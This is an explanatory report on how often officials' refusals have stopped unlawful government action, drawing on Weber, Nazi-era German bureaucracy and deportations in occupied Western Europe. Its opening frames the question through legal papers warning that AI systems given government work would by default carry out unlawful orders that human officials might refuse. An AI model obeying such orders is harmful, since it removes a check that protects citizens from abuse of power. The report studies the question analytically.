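# How often refusal by officials has stopped unlawful government action

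## What counts as refusal, and what counts as stopping an order

A president who wants to arrest a critic, withhold a grant or alter a vote total needs police officers, accountants or election clerks to do the work, and any of them may decline. Many people argue that because a leader cannot carry out an unlawful order alone, officials who refuse will sooner or later bring unlawful rule to a halt. To test that claim against the record, which runs from the 1930s to 2026, we need to know how often officials refused, how often a refusal stopped the act rather than delaying it, and how many orders leaders never gave because they expected a refusal.

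Legal scholars have a new reason to ask how often refusal by officials has stopped unlawful government action, because governments may soon hand much official work to AI systems. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) warns that these systems would by default obey orders that people might resist. That matters only to the extent that human refusal has worked in the past. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that it has, since an elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need the army, the police and the civil service, whose members might not go along. For this it cites an unpublished manuscript on automation and democratic decline, not a count of cases.

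### Weber's account and its two predictions

Most scholars of officialdom start from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), who described an "ideal type" of bureaucracy, a simplified model against which to compare real ones. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) describes its core as a trained and disciplined staff who work in a hierarchy and follow impersonal rules. In Weber's own, more detailed list of features, which appears in Hurst's *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology* (2019), each office has a fixed area of responsibility and higher offices supervise lower ones. Officials conduct business through written files, and the work requires expert training and their full working time. Rules also strictly limit who may command what. Weber contrasted this with older kingdoms, where the ruler carried out the most important measures through personal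 companions and court servants whose commissions were not precisely limited.

Leaders depend on trained officials because of what those officials know. In Weber's view, politicians are amateurs compared with these experts, and officials widen the gap by keeping their knowledge to themselves. If all the officials stopped work, chaos would follow, and the ruler would struggle to replace them from the general population.

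Weber argued that being indispensable does not in itself give officials power, since slaves were indispensable wherever an economy ran on their labour and they did not rule. Rulers cannot do without officials as a body, but Weber likened the single official to a cog in a machine that only the people at the top can start or stop. When one official refuses, the leader loses one person, and much then depends on how hard that person is to replace.

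This account leads to two opposite predictions. One is that a professional civil service will resist illegal commands. If rules limit a minister's authority, an official who is loyal to those rules has no duty to obey an order that exceeds it. The economist Leander Heldring treats this resistance as part of what scholars mean by a "Weberian" service. In *The Cost of State-Building* (2025), he writes that impartial officials should delay carrying out illegal directives or refuse to implement them. He also gives reasons for resistance that do not depend on legality. Officials who believe in their agency's mission put in less effort once the agency abandons it, and officials who care about citizens' welfare answer, in a sense, to citizens as well as to politicians.

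Weber also gave grounds for the other prediction, that the service is a tool for whoever holds power. He thought a civil servant's honour lay in carrying out a superior's order as faithfully as if he agreed with it, even when he has objected and the superior has insisted. Without that self-denial, Weber thought, the whole apparatus would fall apart. Because officials serve an office and not a person, the apparatus will work for anyone who gets control of it, and an occupying army need only change the people at the top. Weber's peacetime example was Bismarck, the German chancellor, who had surrounded himself with dependent ministers and was surprised, when he retired, that they carried on running their departments without him.

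The two predictions conflict less than they seem to. Weber's remark about honour concerns an order that seems *wrong* to the official, such as one to carry out a foolish policy. He does not say there that an official must obey an order that the superior had no legal power to give. A consistent Weberian could administer a tariff he thinks ruinous and still refuse to falsify the customs records. But someone has to decide whether an order is unlawful or only unwise, and that is often a single official who has little time and faces disagreement from the superior's lawyers.

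A larger difficulty is that a leader who controls the legislature can change the law first, and officials' loyalty to rules then gives no protection. Heldring notes that the Nazi government went to great lengths to legalise its persecution inside Germany before carrying it out, so it is unclear whether its officials would have acted the same under illegal directives. This is roughly why Nemeth, in *Reclaiming Weber*, calls bureaucracy a conditional safeguard for democracy, one that depends on officials' ethics and professional integrity as well as their technical capacity. If she is right, a bureaucracy's formal structure does not show whether it will protect democracy, so the evidence has to come from what its officials did.

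Whether officials ought to resist is a separate question. Ingber (2023), in *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State*, writes that American writers tend towards two extremes. Some see an unaccountable "deep state" that obstructs an elected president, while others see a needed constraint on a president whom Congress and the courts have failed to check. Both groups assume that the resistance has an effect.

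### Refusal and other kinds of resistance

*Refusal* means that an official decides not to carry out an order and the superior knows it, whether or not the official then resigns or loses the job. The public may never find out. Some US employees who disobey see no benefit in publicity because known whistleblowers become targets, according to *The third option for federal employees faced with illegal orders* (2025), a commentary from Brookings, the Washington research institute. Any count based on public sources will therefore be too low, by an amount that nobody has measured.

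*Compliance* means carrying out the order, willingly or not. *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* (Gotbaum and O'Keefe, 2026) reports that in 2025 many staff at the US Social Security Administration complied because they feared dismissal, continuing to give a government cost-cutting team access to personal records after a court had forbidden it. The government argued that the team needed the records to find waste and fraud, and the Supreme Court suspended the ban that June.

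Resignation is harder to classify because it can accompany a refusal or replace one. An official who says no and then resigns has refused, but one who leaves quietly for another job has not, even if the order was the reason. Brookings gives examples of refusal with and without resignation. In February 2025, several Justice Department officials resigned rather than obey a directive to drop a corruption case against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York, and another official then signed the motion to dismiss it. The department's leaders maintained that they had the authority to end the case. Around the same time, Brian Driscoll, the acting director of the FBI, refused to dismiss agents who had investigated the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, but did not resign. The difference matters to the leader because a resignation empties the post without the need for a dismissal.

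Much resistance is covert. In a 2016 catalogue of tactics on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the legal scholar Jennifer Nou lists the slowdown, in which employees do their jobs but deliberately work slowly. *Dissenting from Within* (Shinar 2013) describes a spectrum from open defiance to acts that look like ordinary administration, such as reading an instruction narrowly or putting it at the bottom of the pile. Such quiet non-performance may well be more common than refusal, and it is harder to study because from outside it looks the same as overwork or incompetence.

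Leaking differs from refusal because the leaker may carry out the order in full and then tell a journalist. A 2026 article by O'Keefe and colleagues lists the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq among the scandals that came to light because employees spoke up. In both cases, the harm happened before it was exposed.

All of these create *friction*, meaning the delay, cost, exposure and failure that officials add to an unlawful act. Officials can create a lot of friction even where they rarely refuse, and a leader may care more about the friction than about the refusals. But evidence of foot-dragging or leaks does not show that officials refuse.

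Refusal by an official also differs from civil disobedience by a citizen. Shinar points out that officials have not just an opinion about the law but a legal power to act on it, a duty to use that power and usually an oath. A citizen who disobeys withholds one person's cooperation, while an official may be withholding something the act cannot do without, such as a *required signature*, a step that the law reserves to a particular office and without which the act has no legal force. The leader usually responds with *replacement*, which means removing or bypassing the official so that someone else performs the act. Replacement is hardest where the official holds an *independent office*, a post whose holder the leader cannot lawfully dismiss.

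### How firmly is the order unlawful?

People who refuse orders nearly always call them unlawful, and people who give them nearly always disagree, so this report grades each order by how well its unlawfulness has been established. The top grade covers orders that a court or an official inquiry later found unlawful. The middle grade covers orders that the official judged unlawful at the time, with no later ruling. The bottom grade covers untested orders, which critics call illegal and the government calls legal, with no ruling and no judgement by the official at the time. Only the top two grades count as *unlawful orders*, but the untested ones still show something about how officials behave under pressure.

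Officials can be mistaken about whether an order is lawful. After the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), public officials across the South resisted the ruling, many of them insisting that the Court had exceeded its powers. Shinar counts this among the main instances of official resistance in the United States. By their own account, those officials were refusing unlawful commands. The courts held otherwise, so the middle grade has to exclude any order that a court later upheld.

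US federal law forbids agencies to punish many civil servants for refusing an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. The protection does not cover policy-making posts, the FBI or the intelligence agencies, according to the text in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's report on the *Follow the Rules Act* (2017). Gotbaum and O'Keefe explain that bodies such as the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, make the final decision on whether the order was unlawful, rather than the employee.

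Court findings also have weaknesses. They can be provisional, as the Social Security case shows. They can also come years later, when judges under a new government rule on acts that were legal at the time. Officials could not have relied on such a ruling when they acted.

### What became of the order?

The other scale records the *outcome*, or what happened to the act. An invented case helps distinguish the five possible outcomes. Three weeks before an election, a minister orders the director of a licensing office to cancel the licence of a radio station that has criticised the government. The statute requires a hearing first, and the station has not had one. The director replies in writing that the order is illegal and that she will not sign.

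| Outcome | Meaning | In the radio case |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | The act never happens | The minister gives up and the station keeps its licence |
| Changed | A different act takes its place | The minister settles for a formal warning |
| Delayed | The act happens as ordered, but late | The director holds out for ten days, then signs |
| Done by someone else | Another person performs the act | The minister dismisses the director and her successor signs |
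| Unaffected | The refusal makes no difference | The transmitter company had acted on the minister's announcement before the director replied |

Real cases will fall between these categories. Suppose the minister needs a month to find a successor willing to shut the station down. The outcome is "done by someone else", but the station has stayed on the air through the election, and the minister presumably wanted it silenced before the vote. Calling that "stopped" would overstate what the director's refusal achieved, but the delay was part of what it achieved. A sensible record would therefore include who performed the act, how long the refusal delayed it, and whether the act still served its purpose when it came.

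An order may be stopped after an official refuses it without the refusal being the cause. If a judge suspends the cancellation on the second day, the station survives mainly because of the judge, even if the director's letter was the best evidence in court. To credit the refusal, we need some sign that the leader gave way because of it or could find no way around it. The director's legal position affects whether there is a lawful way around her. If the statute reserves cancellation to her, her deputy's signature is void and the minister has to replace her. If her office is independent, he cannot lawfully replace her. He may still get his way in practice, because the station will go off the air if the engineers act on the void signature.

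The two scales also interact in a way that can distort any tally. Suppose the successor signs, the station sues, and a court annuls the cancellation because the station had no hearing. The order then goes into the top grade. If the minister had given up instead, the station would have had nothing to sue over, and only the director's letter would support the claim that the order was unlawful. Courts therefore tend to rule on acts that went ahead. A tally that relies only on court findings will miss many of the refusals that worked, while one that also accepts officials' own judgements will include some refusals by officials who misread the law. Neither tally would count *anticipated refusal*, where the minister expects the director to refuse and so never sends the order.

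## What the archives show about German officials and the persecution of the Jews

The persecution and murder of Europe's Jews between 1933 and 1945 required the work of a very large number of German officials, who left an enormous quantity of documents. The political scientist Raul Hilberg used these documents in *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961) to work out what each office had done. Berg (2011) explains that Hilberg set out to rely only on documents the perpetrators had written. These usually show who drafted a decree or ordered a train, but seldom whether the drafter believed in the decree. An official who quietly avoided acting on a file may have left no trace.

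### Four hierarchies and a sequence of steps

In Hilberg's account, four hierarchies shared the work of persecuting the Jews, and no single ministry ran it. The civil service drafted the decrees and collected the money. The army governed much of the occupied territory, and in 1941 it agreed to supply the mobile killing units in the Soviet Union with quarters, petrol and rations. Industry bought up Jewish firms, employed forced labourers and delivered the gas to Auschwitz. The Nazi party contributed its sense of mission and, through the SS, its own security and police organisation.

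In a chapter called "Reflections" (translated into German in Müller-Plantenberg, 2019, *Reflexionen*), Hilberg argues that any operation of this kind must pass through definition, concentration and killing. The perpetrators cannot kill a scattered group without first gathering it, and cannot gather it without knowing who belongs to it. Expropriation is not strictly necessary, but in this case it followed every step: dismissals and forced sales of businesses after definition, forced labour and starvation rations after concentration, and the seizure of personal belongings after the killing. Hilberg thought that nobody had planned the whole sequence in advance, but he wrote that the first civil servant to define "non-Aryan" in an ordinance, early in 1933, had sealed the fate of European Jewry.

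Very little of this work required new people. Only a handful of officials worked on it full time, and Hilberg describes the rest as part-timers. Even Adolf Eichmann, who worked at the SS's security headquarters in Berlin organising deportations, had a second job settling ethnic Germans, and the commandant of Auschwitz also ran an industrial enterprise next to the gas chambers. Lozowick writes in *Malice in Action* that Eichmann's department had dozens of staff, when most government departments had five or six. Michman (2017) points out in *Getting it Right, Getting it Wrong* that the killing had no designated budget.

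If Hilberg is right that existing staff and routines were enough to carry out the persecution, most officials received only familiar forms about matters they normally handled, with nothing in them to show when to refuse.

### Three offices at work

The interior ministry's main contribution was to define who counted as Jewish. Its 1935 rules included anyone with three or four Jewish grandparents, and anyone with two who belonged to the Jewish religious community or had a Jewish spouse. The rules put other people with two Jewish grandparents in an intermediate category, *Mischlinge* ("mixed-bloods") of the first degree. Bernhard Lösener, the ministry's specialist, wrote or helped to write 27 anti-Jewish decrees, including the one that set these rules.

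By September 1941 the interior ministry was sometimes contributing little more than its name. Friedrich Suhr, an officer in Eichmann's department, prepared the detailed instructions that made Jews wear a yellow star and restricted their travel, and Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security headquarters, signed them. But the instructions went out under the interior ministry's heading, which Lozowick thinks was meant to ensure that every authority would cooperate. They would have looked like ordinary ministerial instructions to a local police station.

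The finance administration could begin with an existing tax, the Reich flight tax, which an earlier government had introduced in 1931 to keep capital in the country. Under the Nazis, it fell mainly on Jews who were trying to escape. According to Hilberg, the tax raised 900 million Reichsmarks, and a special levy on Jewish property raised 1.127 billion.

After deportations from Germany began in October 1941, the authorities needed a rule for the property deportees left behind. The Eleventh Ordinance to the Reich Citizenship Law, issued on 25 November, took away the citizenship of Jews who left the country and transferred their property to the state. Deportees therefore lost both when the police forced them across the border. Lozowick notes that many of the ordinance's paragraphs protected non-Jewish creditors, who might otherwise have lost money.

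The local procedure was just as careful. Deportees filled out a standard declaration of assets, and court representatives came to the assembly points to transfer the deportees' real estate to the state. Deportees could keep a copy of the deed until they reached Poland, where the guards were to take it. Eichmann's department, which had no budget for the deportations, took a share of the assets before the finance ministry got the rest. In December 1941 Suhr told local offices to collect at least a quarter of each person's assets for a special account, and suggested telling the victims that the money would pay for their transport and provisions.

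The Reichsbahn, the national railway, had about 1.4 million staff in 1942, according to The Jewish Press. It handled the deportation trains as chartered traffic. In an interview reproduced in Facing History's *The "Special Trains"*, Hilberg explains that Eichmann's office ordered the trains and paid one-way fares for the deportees. Children under ten travelled at half price and those under four travelled free, while the guards needed return tickets. Because the office had difficulty paying, the railway granted it group fares, as it would have for an excursion. Hilberg saw no difference in this respect between the railways and the most extreme SS units. Michman quotes him as saying that everyone came at the destruction "from the same vantage point: a problem had to be solved".

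### What objections achieved

German officials objected, and Hilberg summarises many of their letters. Most of the writers complained about the effect on their own district or on the war effort.

Friedrich Übelhör governed the district around Lodz, in annexed Poland. In autumn 1941 he learned that 20,000 Jews and 5,000 Roma were on their way to an already overcrowded ghetto there. In a report to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, he predicted seven people to a room, disrupted factories and uncontrollable epidemics. Himmler replied that war production had become the favourite reason for opposing anything. When Übelhör wrote again and proposed sending the trains to Warsaw, Himmler reminded him that he was addressing a superior and said he would accept no more letters from Übelhör's office. The first train arrived on 16 October, and by 4 November all 20,000 Jews were in the ghetto.

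The objections from Minsk had slightly more effect. In November 1941 the regional army commander protested that Army Group Centre needed the railway for supplies. The civilian governor, Wilhelm Kube, wrote in December that the Jews arriving from Germany included decorated war veterans, and that he did not want to give orders about their treatment himself. He had no such scruple about the local Jews, whom he compared to animals. The trains from Germany stopped for the winter and started again in May 1942, a delay of about half a year. By the end of July Kube had reported that about 55,000 Jews had been killed in his territory in ten weeks.

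Hilberg thought the killers' distress was a more serious obstacle than any administrative problem. In autumn 1941 Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, the SS and police commander in central Russia, told Himmler to look at the eyes of the men who had been shooting, and said the men were "finished" for the rest of their lives. The SS went on killing but looked for methods that its men could bear. According to Hilberg, the results included gas vans, gas chambers, and the use of Ukrainian, Lithuanian and Latvian auxiliaries to shoot women and children. The new methods removed a limit on how many people the SS could kill.

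One of the clearest refusals in Hilberg's book came from the Gestapo, the secret police. At a conference in 1942, army officers and doctors asked two Gestapo men to take over Soviet prisoners of war with tuberculosis or syphilis and kill them in a concentration camp. The two replied indignantly that they were not the army's hangmen. This comes from a 1947 affidavit by one of them, Kurt Lindow, who by then had good reason to say he had refused. Even by his account, the dispute was over who should do the killing.

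The objections that came closest to stopping anything concerned the half-Jews. From January 1942 the SS and party representatives pressed to deport most of them. Others proposed to sterilise them, which officials calculated would require 700,000 hospital days. In March Wilhelm Stuckart, the state secretary at the interior ministry and Lösener's superior, wrote to his counterparts opposing deportation. He argued that half-Jews were working and fighting for Germany, that Hitler had personally raised some of them to a better status, and that their many German relatives would resent it. His decisive point was that deportation would throw away the half of their blood that was German. He preferred to let them die out naturally over thirty or forty years.

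The justice ministry then sent a different proposal, and the matter rested until September, when rumours of deportation started again and Lösener wrote to Himmler repeating Stuckart's argument. The general deportation never came, and most half-Jews in Germany survived the war. It is hard to say how much of this the interior ministry achieved, since Hitler himself was reluctant to unsettle so many German families. Stuckart and Lösener had argued for exempting one group, the half-Jews, from deportation, on racist premises that everyone in the correspondence accepted, and neither had refused to do anything.

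Lösener also tried to leave. By his post-war account, he learned in December 1941 that the SS had shot a trainload of deported Berlin Jews near Riga, and he told Stuckart that he could no longer stay in his post. Stuckart answered that such things happened on the highest orders. Lösener remained until 1943, when he obtained a transfer to an administrative court. His account is self-interested, but it is consistent with what followed, since he suffered little for his request and the deportations continued.

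### Were these officials obeying?

The greatest weakness of the German case as evidence about refusal is that many of the officials may have wanted to do what they did. Hannah Arendt, who reported on Eichmann's trial in 1961, thought he had no motive beyond his own advancement and "never realized what he was doing". Lozowick went through the department's papers and came to the opposite view. Suhr and his colleagues drafted many of the orders signed by their superiors, who often lacked the time or the detailed knowledge to do it themselves, and some directives existed because officers in the field wanted them. Lozowick also describes a mood of glee at a meeting in Prague in October 1941, citing minutes in which Heydrich, Eichmann and others discussed moving the region's Jews into a camp where they would have to dig their own dwellings in the earth.

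This is strong evidence about a department of SS officers who had chosen their careers and whose main task was persecution, but it tells us less about a tax clerk in Cologne. Michman makes the wider case, citing a draft law on the status of the Jews that a committee from several ministries produced on 6 April 1933, before Hitler had been in power for ten weeks. The draft referred to freeing the German people from an alien power that had controlled them in their own home. Many of the committee's members were not Nazis and had entered office under the democratic Weimar Republic. Local boycotts and violence had started even earlier, without any decree. Michman therefore thinks Hilberg gave too much weight to the bureaucracy and too little to antisemitism across German society. However, the committee members might have been writing what they supposed their new masters wanted, and Michman accepts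 that many people simply adapted very fast.

The killing also involved much more than paperwork, and some of the killers could not have mistaken what they were doing for administrative work. Schlott's *With a Penetrating Gaze from the Sidelines* opens with the town of Buczacz in eastern Galicia, where the last round of murders, in 1943, consisted of beating 600 Jews to death in the streets.

Hilberg was closer to his critics than this makes him sound. In a 2004 review of the book's third edition, the historian Tom Lawson points out that the bureaucracy Hilberg described drove events from below as much as from above, and that its members acted on a "shared comprehension" of what the regime was for. Later regional studies fit that picture quite well. Lawson cites Dieter Pohl's finding that in occupied Poland the impetus for mass murder came more from the practical problems of the occupation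 than from decisions in Berlin. Hilberg later conceded that orders alone would never have been enough.

If most officials agreed with the policy, their compliance is weak evidence about what reluctant officials do under orders, the question Stanley Milgram later studied in the laboratory. The case is still relevant because people who expect officials to stop an unlawful government assume that enough of them will object to what it does, and in 1933 a new government quickly found that many did not. Ministers also used the civil service law of April 1933 to dismiss Jewish officials and political opponents, who would have been among the most likely to object.

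### Persecution made lawful first

The German case is also a weak test because, as Heldring pointed out, the government inside Germany usually changed the law before it acted. After March 1933 the cabinet could pass laws without parliament, so an official who checked the legality of making Jews wear stars or confiscating their furniture would have found a rule that looked valid. He could still have refused such an order on moral grounds, but he would have had trouble arguing that it was illegal.

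Courts have since taken different views of this legislation. The Allied tribunal at Nuremberg could punish crimes against humanity whether or not they had broken German law, but only if they were connected with the war. Hilberg reports that the prosecution failed to establish that connection for the decrees issued before 1939. The judges could not convict Hjalmar Schacht, the former economics minister, of crimes against humanity, because he had taken part in seizing Jewish property only before the war. In 1968, however, West Germany's Constitutional Court held that the Eleventh Ordinance had been void from the start because it contradicted justice to an intolerable degree. The ordinance is therefore among the orders that a court has found unlawful, though the ruling came 27 years after it was issued.

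No published law ever permitted the killing of Jews, and murder remained a crime under the German penal code. The SS still kept up a semblance of legality. Horst Bender, a judge on Himmler's staff, advised that a man who killed Jews without orders for purely political motives need not be punished unless discipline required it. If his motive was selfish, sadistic or sexual, Bender advised that he be charged with murder or manslaughter.

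Refusals of orders to kill are therefore the best German evidence on how officials respond to orders that are illegal under their own country's law. The cases that stand out concern either the "euthanasia" programme, in which doctors and nurses killed patients with mental illnesses and disabilities, or the shooting of civilians and prisoners in the occupied territories.

### The judge and the "euthanasia" killings

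Lothar Kreyssig was a judge in Brandenburg who supervised the guardianship of people with mental disabilities. In 1940 he noticed that an unusual number of his wards were dying soon after the authorities moved them to another institution. He guessed that they were being killed, wrote to the justice minister, Franz Gürtner, and filed a murder complaint against Philipp Bouhler, one of the two men Hitler had put in charge of the killing programme. He also forbade the institutions in his area to transfer any of his wards without his consent.

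Gürtner called Kreyssig in and showed him a letter from Hitler, written in October 1939 to assure the doctors that nobody would prosecute them. Kreyssig replied that such a letter could not make law, and he would not withdraw his instructions. Gürtner told him that a judge who did not accept the Führer's will as a source of law could not remain a judge. The ministry put Kreyssig on leave that December and retired him in 1942. He was never imprisoned, and he spent the rest of the war on his farm.

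As far as historians know, no other German judge tried to stop the programme. In April 1941 Franz Schlegelberger, who was running the justice ministry after Gürtner's death, assembled the country's senior judges and prosecutors in Berlin and had the organisers explain the killings to them. Nobody in the room is known to have objected. Hitler halted the central gassing programme that August, after some 70,000 deaths. By then patients' relatives were talking about the killings, and the bishop of Münster, Clemens August von Galen, had denounced them from the pulpit. Public protest probably influenced Hitler's decision a good deal, but Kreyssig's refusal, nine months earlier, had no visible effect on it. Institutions went on killing patients by starvation and drugs, and estimates of the total number of deaths reach 200,000.

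### The men who would not shoot

At postwar trials, many defendants pleaded that they would have been shot if they had disobeyed. The historian David Kitterman, in *Those Who Said "No!"* (1988), tested that claim by searching mostly the records of postwar investigations for Germans who had refused to execute civilians or prisoners. In his sample of 85 cases, he found nobody who had demonstrably lost his life for refusing. More than half suffered no harm. The others mostly received reprimands, transfers or slower promotion, and some went to combat units.

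Nikolaus Hornig, a police officer and lawyer who refused to have his men shoot Soviet prisoners, received the harshest treatment. He had told his men that the military penal code did not oblige them to carry out a criminal order, which was a fair reading of the code at the time. The SS held him at Buchenwald concentration camp, and he survived.

Kitterman's sample contains only refusals that left a record, and nobody knows how many men received such orders, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate. A man who was shot on the spot could have disappeared from the files, but defence lawyers had every incentive to find such a case and never proved one in decades of trials. German military courts did, however, sentence thousands of soldiers to death for desertion and for undermining morale, and a private who had heard of those sentences might well have believed that he too would be executed for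 refusing.

Refusing to shoot was often possible, and the consequences were fairly mild, at least for those who tried it. This was partly because one man's refusal did not threaten the killing. His commander could excuse him and turn to the next man, and had no need to make a martyr of him. Sometimes a refusal may have gained the victims a few hours or days, and local refusals had more effect in some of the occupied countries. But no refusal by a German official or soldier is known to have ended the shootings, and in the cases Kitterman collected, somebody else usually carried out the order.

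## What comparisons between places show about wartime deportations

Comparing places that had a capable administration with similar places that had a weaker one can show how much the wartime deportations depended on officials doing their jobs well. Archives cannot show this, though they can show that one official objected or that one policeman would not shoot. The deportations should have gone badly in the well-run places if professional officials resist deportation orders, and smoothly if officials serve whoever is in charge.

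### A border inside Germany

Heldring made this comparison along the former borders of Prussia, the state that unified Germany in 1871. From 1808 Prussia gave its towns wide powers of self-government, while a Bavarian town could not hire staff without approval from higher authorities. He argues that this left formerly Prussian towns with more capable local governments. In the 1920s and 1930s those towns still raised more tax per head and divided their staff among more specialised jobs.

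Heldring's main sample is 525 municipalities within 50 kilometres of the old border. By the 1930s, neighbouring towns on either side had the same national government, but their local governments had different histories. He treats this as a natural experiment, in which places fell into groups almost as if assigned at random. The comparison is valid only if the two sides were otherwise alike. He finds no significant difference between them in medieval pogroms, the size of the Jewish population before the war, or the Nazi vote of 1933. He gets similar results when he counts as Prussian only the lands that Prussia acquired by accident, such as Cleves, whose ruler had died without a male heir.

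The Gestapo ran the deportations, and historians disagree about how much municipal staff contributed. In Leipzig, the police learned on 9 January 1942 that a transport was coming, and eight days later the mayor met the heads of the police, finance and labour offices. The city provided a school as an assembly point. City staff also corrected the list of deportees, adding names they thought were missing and removing people they believed had died. Leipzig was in Saxony, so this kind of help was not limited to Prussia.

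After adjusting for the number of Jews living in each place in 1939, Heldring finds that 36% more were deported from formerly Prussian municipalities. This figure is an approximation. His regression coefficient is 0.37 in natural logarithms, which converts to about 45% (e^0.37 − 1). A municipality with average characteristics would have had 126 deportees on the Prussian side and 88 on the other. The difference arose mostly early in the war, so it partly reflects faster deportation on the Prussian side.

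To test whether bigger trains or harsher escorts could explain the higher deportations from Prussian towns, Heldring assembled records of 425 transports and compared stops inside and outside former Prussia on the same train. The stops include towns from which trucks took people to the station. He estimates that 74% more people were deported from the Prussian stops, though an exact conversion of his estimate gives about twice as many. However, this sample covers all of Germany, and without Berlin the difference shrinks to roughly what he found along the border. He also counts everyone deported from a town in the month the train stopped there, so the figures don't match people to trains precisely where several trains stopped in one month.

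Greater antisemitism in Prussian towns does not seem to explain the difference. Heldring examines 744 antisemitic incidents from before the Nazis took power, including beatings and attacks on shops, and finds that they were no more common on the Prussian side. Nazi storm troopers were responsible for most of these incidents, and local government neither helped nor hindered them in any systematic way. This suggests that the later difference came from the work of local offices.

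An earlier draft of the study found that the more efficient local governments had also protected Jews better before 1933, when protection was national policy, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is an Efficient Government Always a Good Thing?* (2022). The 2025 version finds no such difference. The study is therefore better evidence that capable administrations carry out persecution than that they prevent violence.

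### Where the difference was larger

Heldring also divided the municipalities into halves in four ways and estimated the Prussian effect separately in each half.

| What he compared | Prussian effect in the higher half | In the lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi vote in 1933 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Regional party leaders' zeal, measured by early deportations | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Hierarchy, measured by white-collar staff per manual worker | 0.44 | 0.26 |
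| Bureaucratic culture, measured by the share of white-collar staff who were *Beamte* (career officials eligible for tenure) | 0.59 | 0.22 |

Heldring concludes that electoral oversight, leadership and bureaucratic culture all affect whether a leader can misuse a capable state. The figures are only suggestive, because the first three gaps are well within the margin of error. The fourth is close to statistically significant, and it does not fit the expectation that job security encourages refusal. *Beamte* could hold their posts for life, yet the Prussian effect was largest where they made up most of the office staff. Heldring treats their share as a sign of commitment to rules and procedures.

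The study favours Weber's second prediction, that the service is a tool for whoever controls it. Heldring suspects that specialisation helped, because giving each employee a small, familiar task "makes every little step innocuous", as he told Kellogg Insight. He cautions that the data cannot show how officials would have treated illegal directives. He also told Kellogg Insight that the result would not hold everywhere, because strong legal frameworks and political competition have the opposite effect.

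According to Bonnesoeur's *Agency and Administration*, municipal staff had considerable freedom to act, so some may have used it to resist, but the number of people deported from a town cannot show who did. Friedrich Lehmann, the head of Frankfurt's finance department, was an integral part of the city's Nazi administration but worked to get Jews taken off transports, and in 1944 he hid a Jewish woman in his house. In Leipzig, the Leopold family missed a transport because they had gone into hiding, and the Gestapo assumed they had killed themselves. Both cases would lower a city's count, though only Lehmann's involved resistance by an official, and his was covert. The lower numbers outside Prussia could reflect confusion as easily as reluctance.

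### Officials under occupation

Officials in the occupied countries received their orders from an enemy power, which should have made refusal easier to justify. The historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller compare three of these countries in *General Introduction Part II*, a teaching text from the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure (EHRI).

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
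| Jewish population | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
| Share who died | Up to 75% | About 40% | About 25% |
| German authority | Civilian, dominated by the SS and Nazi party | Military | Military in the occupied zone, with a French government at Vichy |
| Share of victims seized by local regular police | 24% | 17% | At least 61%, including deaths in French-run camps |

France had the lowest death rate of the three countries, though it should have had the highest if compliance by local police were the main influence. In July 1942 the Vichy government agreed to hand over foreign and stateless Jews, and French police used French registers to arrest almost 13,000 people in the Paris region. The Germans had about 7,400 police in France, compared with about 100,000 French police. After church leaders protested and the United States applied pressure, the head of state, Philippe Pétain, and his prime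 minister, Pierre Laval, suspended large-scale arrests in early September. As a result, the Germans could not use any of the thirty trains they had set aside for October.

In August 1943 Pétain also refused to strip naturalised Jewish immigrants of their French citizenship, which the Germans wanted as a formal basis for deporting them. The German police then organised their own roundups with the help of French fascists, but they lacked the manpower for very large deportations. Vichy's refusals therefore saved many people, although it had already handed over more than 20,000. The refusals were effective because the Germans could not replace the French police, which gave Vichy leverage that a single constable refusing to make arrests would not have had.

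In Belgium, senior civil servants refused twice, and both times others did the work. The cabinet had gone into exile, so each ministry was run by its top official, the secretary-general. In autumn 1940 the German military administration asked the secretaries-general to issue decrees defining who was Jewish and removing Jews from public office. They declined, so the Germans issued the decrees themselves and left Belgian authorities to apply them. A council of leading jurists raised few objections to passive collaboration, and municipal staff opened the registers of Jews.

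*La Belgique docile* (Van Doorslaer, Debruyne and colleagues, 2007), an inquiry that the Belgian government commissioned at the Senate's request, concluded that the decrees fundamentally violated Belgium's constitution and laws. This puts them in the top grade of unlawful orders. In May 1942 the secretaries-general refused to help conscript Jews for forced labour, and the one responsible resigned. But a new National Labour Office, run by a pro-German Flemish nationalist, already existed, and it organised nine convoys that took 2,252 Jewish workers to camps in northern France.

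Dutch secretaries-general also objected at first, citing their constitution and the Hague Convention of 1907, and then cooperated. City offices supplied expertise. In 1941, for example, Amsterdam's statistics office drew up a map of where Jews lived, which Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German history-teaching site, reproduces. In March 1942 the SS and police chief, Hanns Rauter, told Karel Frederiks, the head of the interior ministry, that Jews were no longer the Dutch civil service's concern. Frederiks protested in private and stayed in office.

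That September the Germans used regular Dutch police to arrest Jews at home during the evening curfew. The police grew reluctant, and within a few weeks the Germans replaced them with units of Dutch Nazis. The deportations continued, and in October, one of the worst months, more than 12,000 people were seized from labour camps and from their families' homes.

### Separating officials from everything else

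EHRI attributes about a third of the gap between the Dutch and Belgian death rates to the Dutch police. Dutch police arrested almost 19% of the country's Jews for deportation, while Belgian police helped arrest about 7% of Belgium's. The difference of 12 percentage points is about a third of the 35-point gap in death rates. But this assumes that nobody else would have made those arrests, and the Germans had already shown that they could find others to do it.

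Several other explanations compete for the rest of the gap:

- **Geography.** The Netherlands was crowded, had little forest, and bordered only Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea. Griffioen and Zeller doubt that this was decisive, because at least 200,000 Dutch men later managed to hide from forced labour.
- **The type of occupation.** Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, give most weight to the German police's freedom of action there. The police could issue temporary exemptions and withdraw them one by one, which kept many people from hiding. In Belgium, violent roundups drove Jews underground early.
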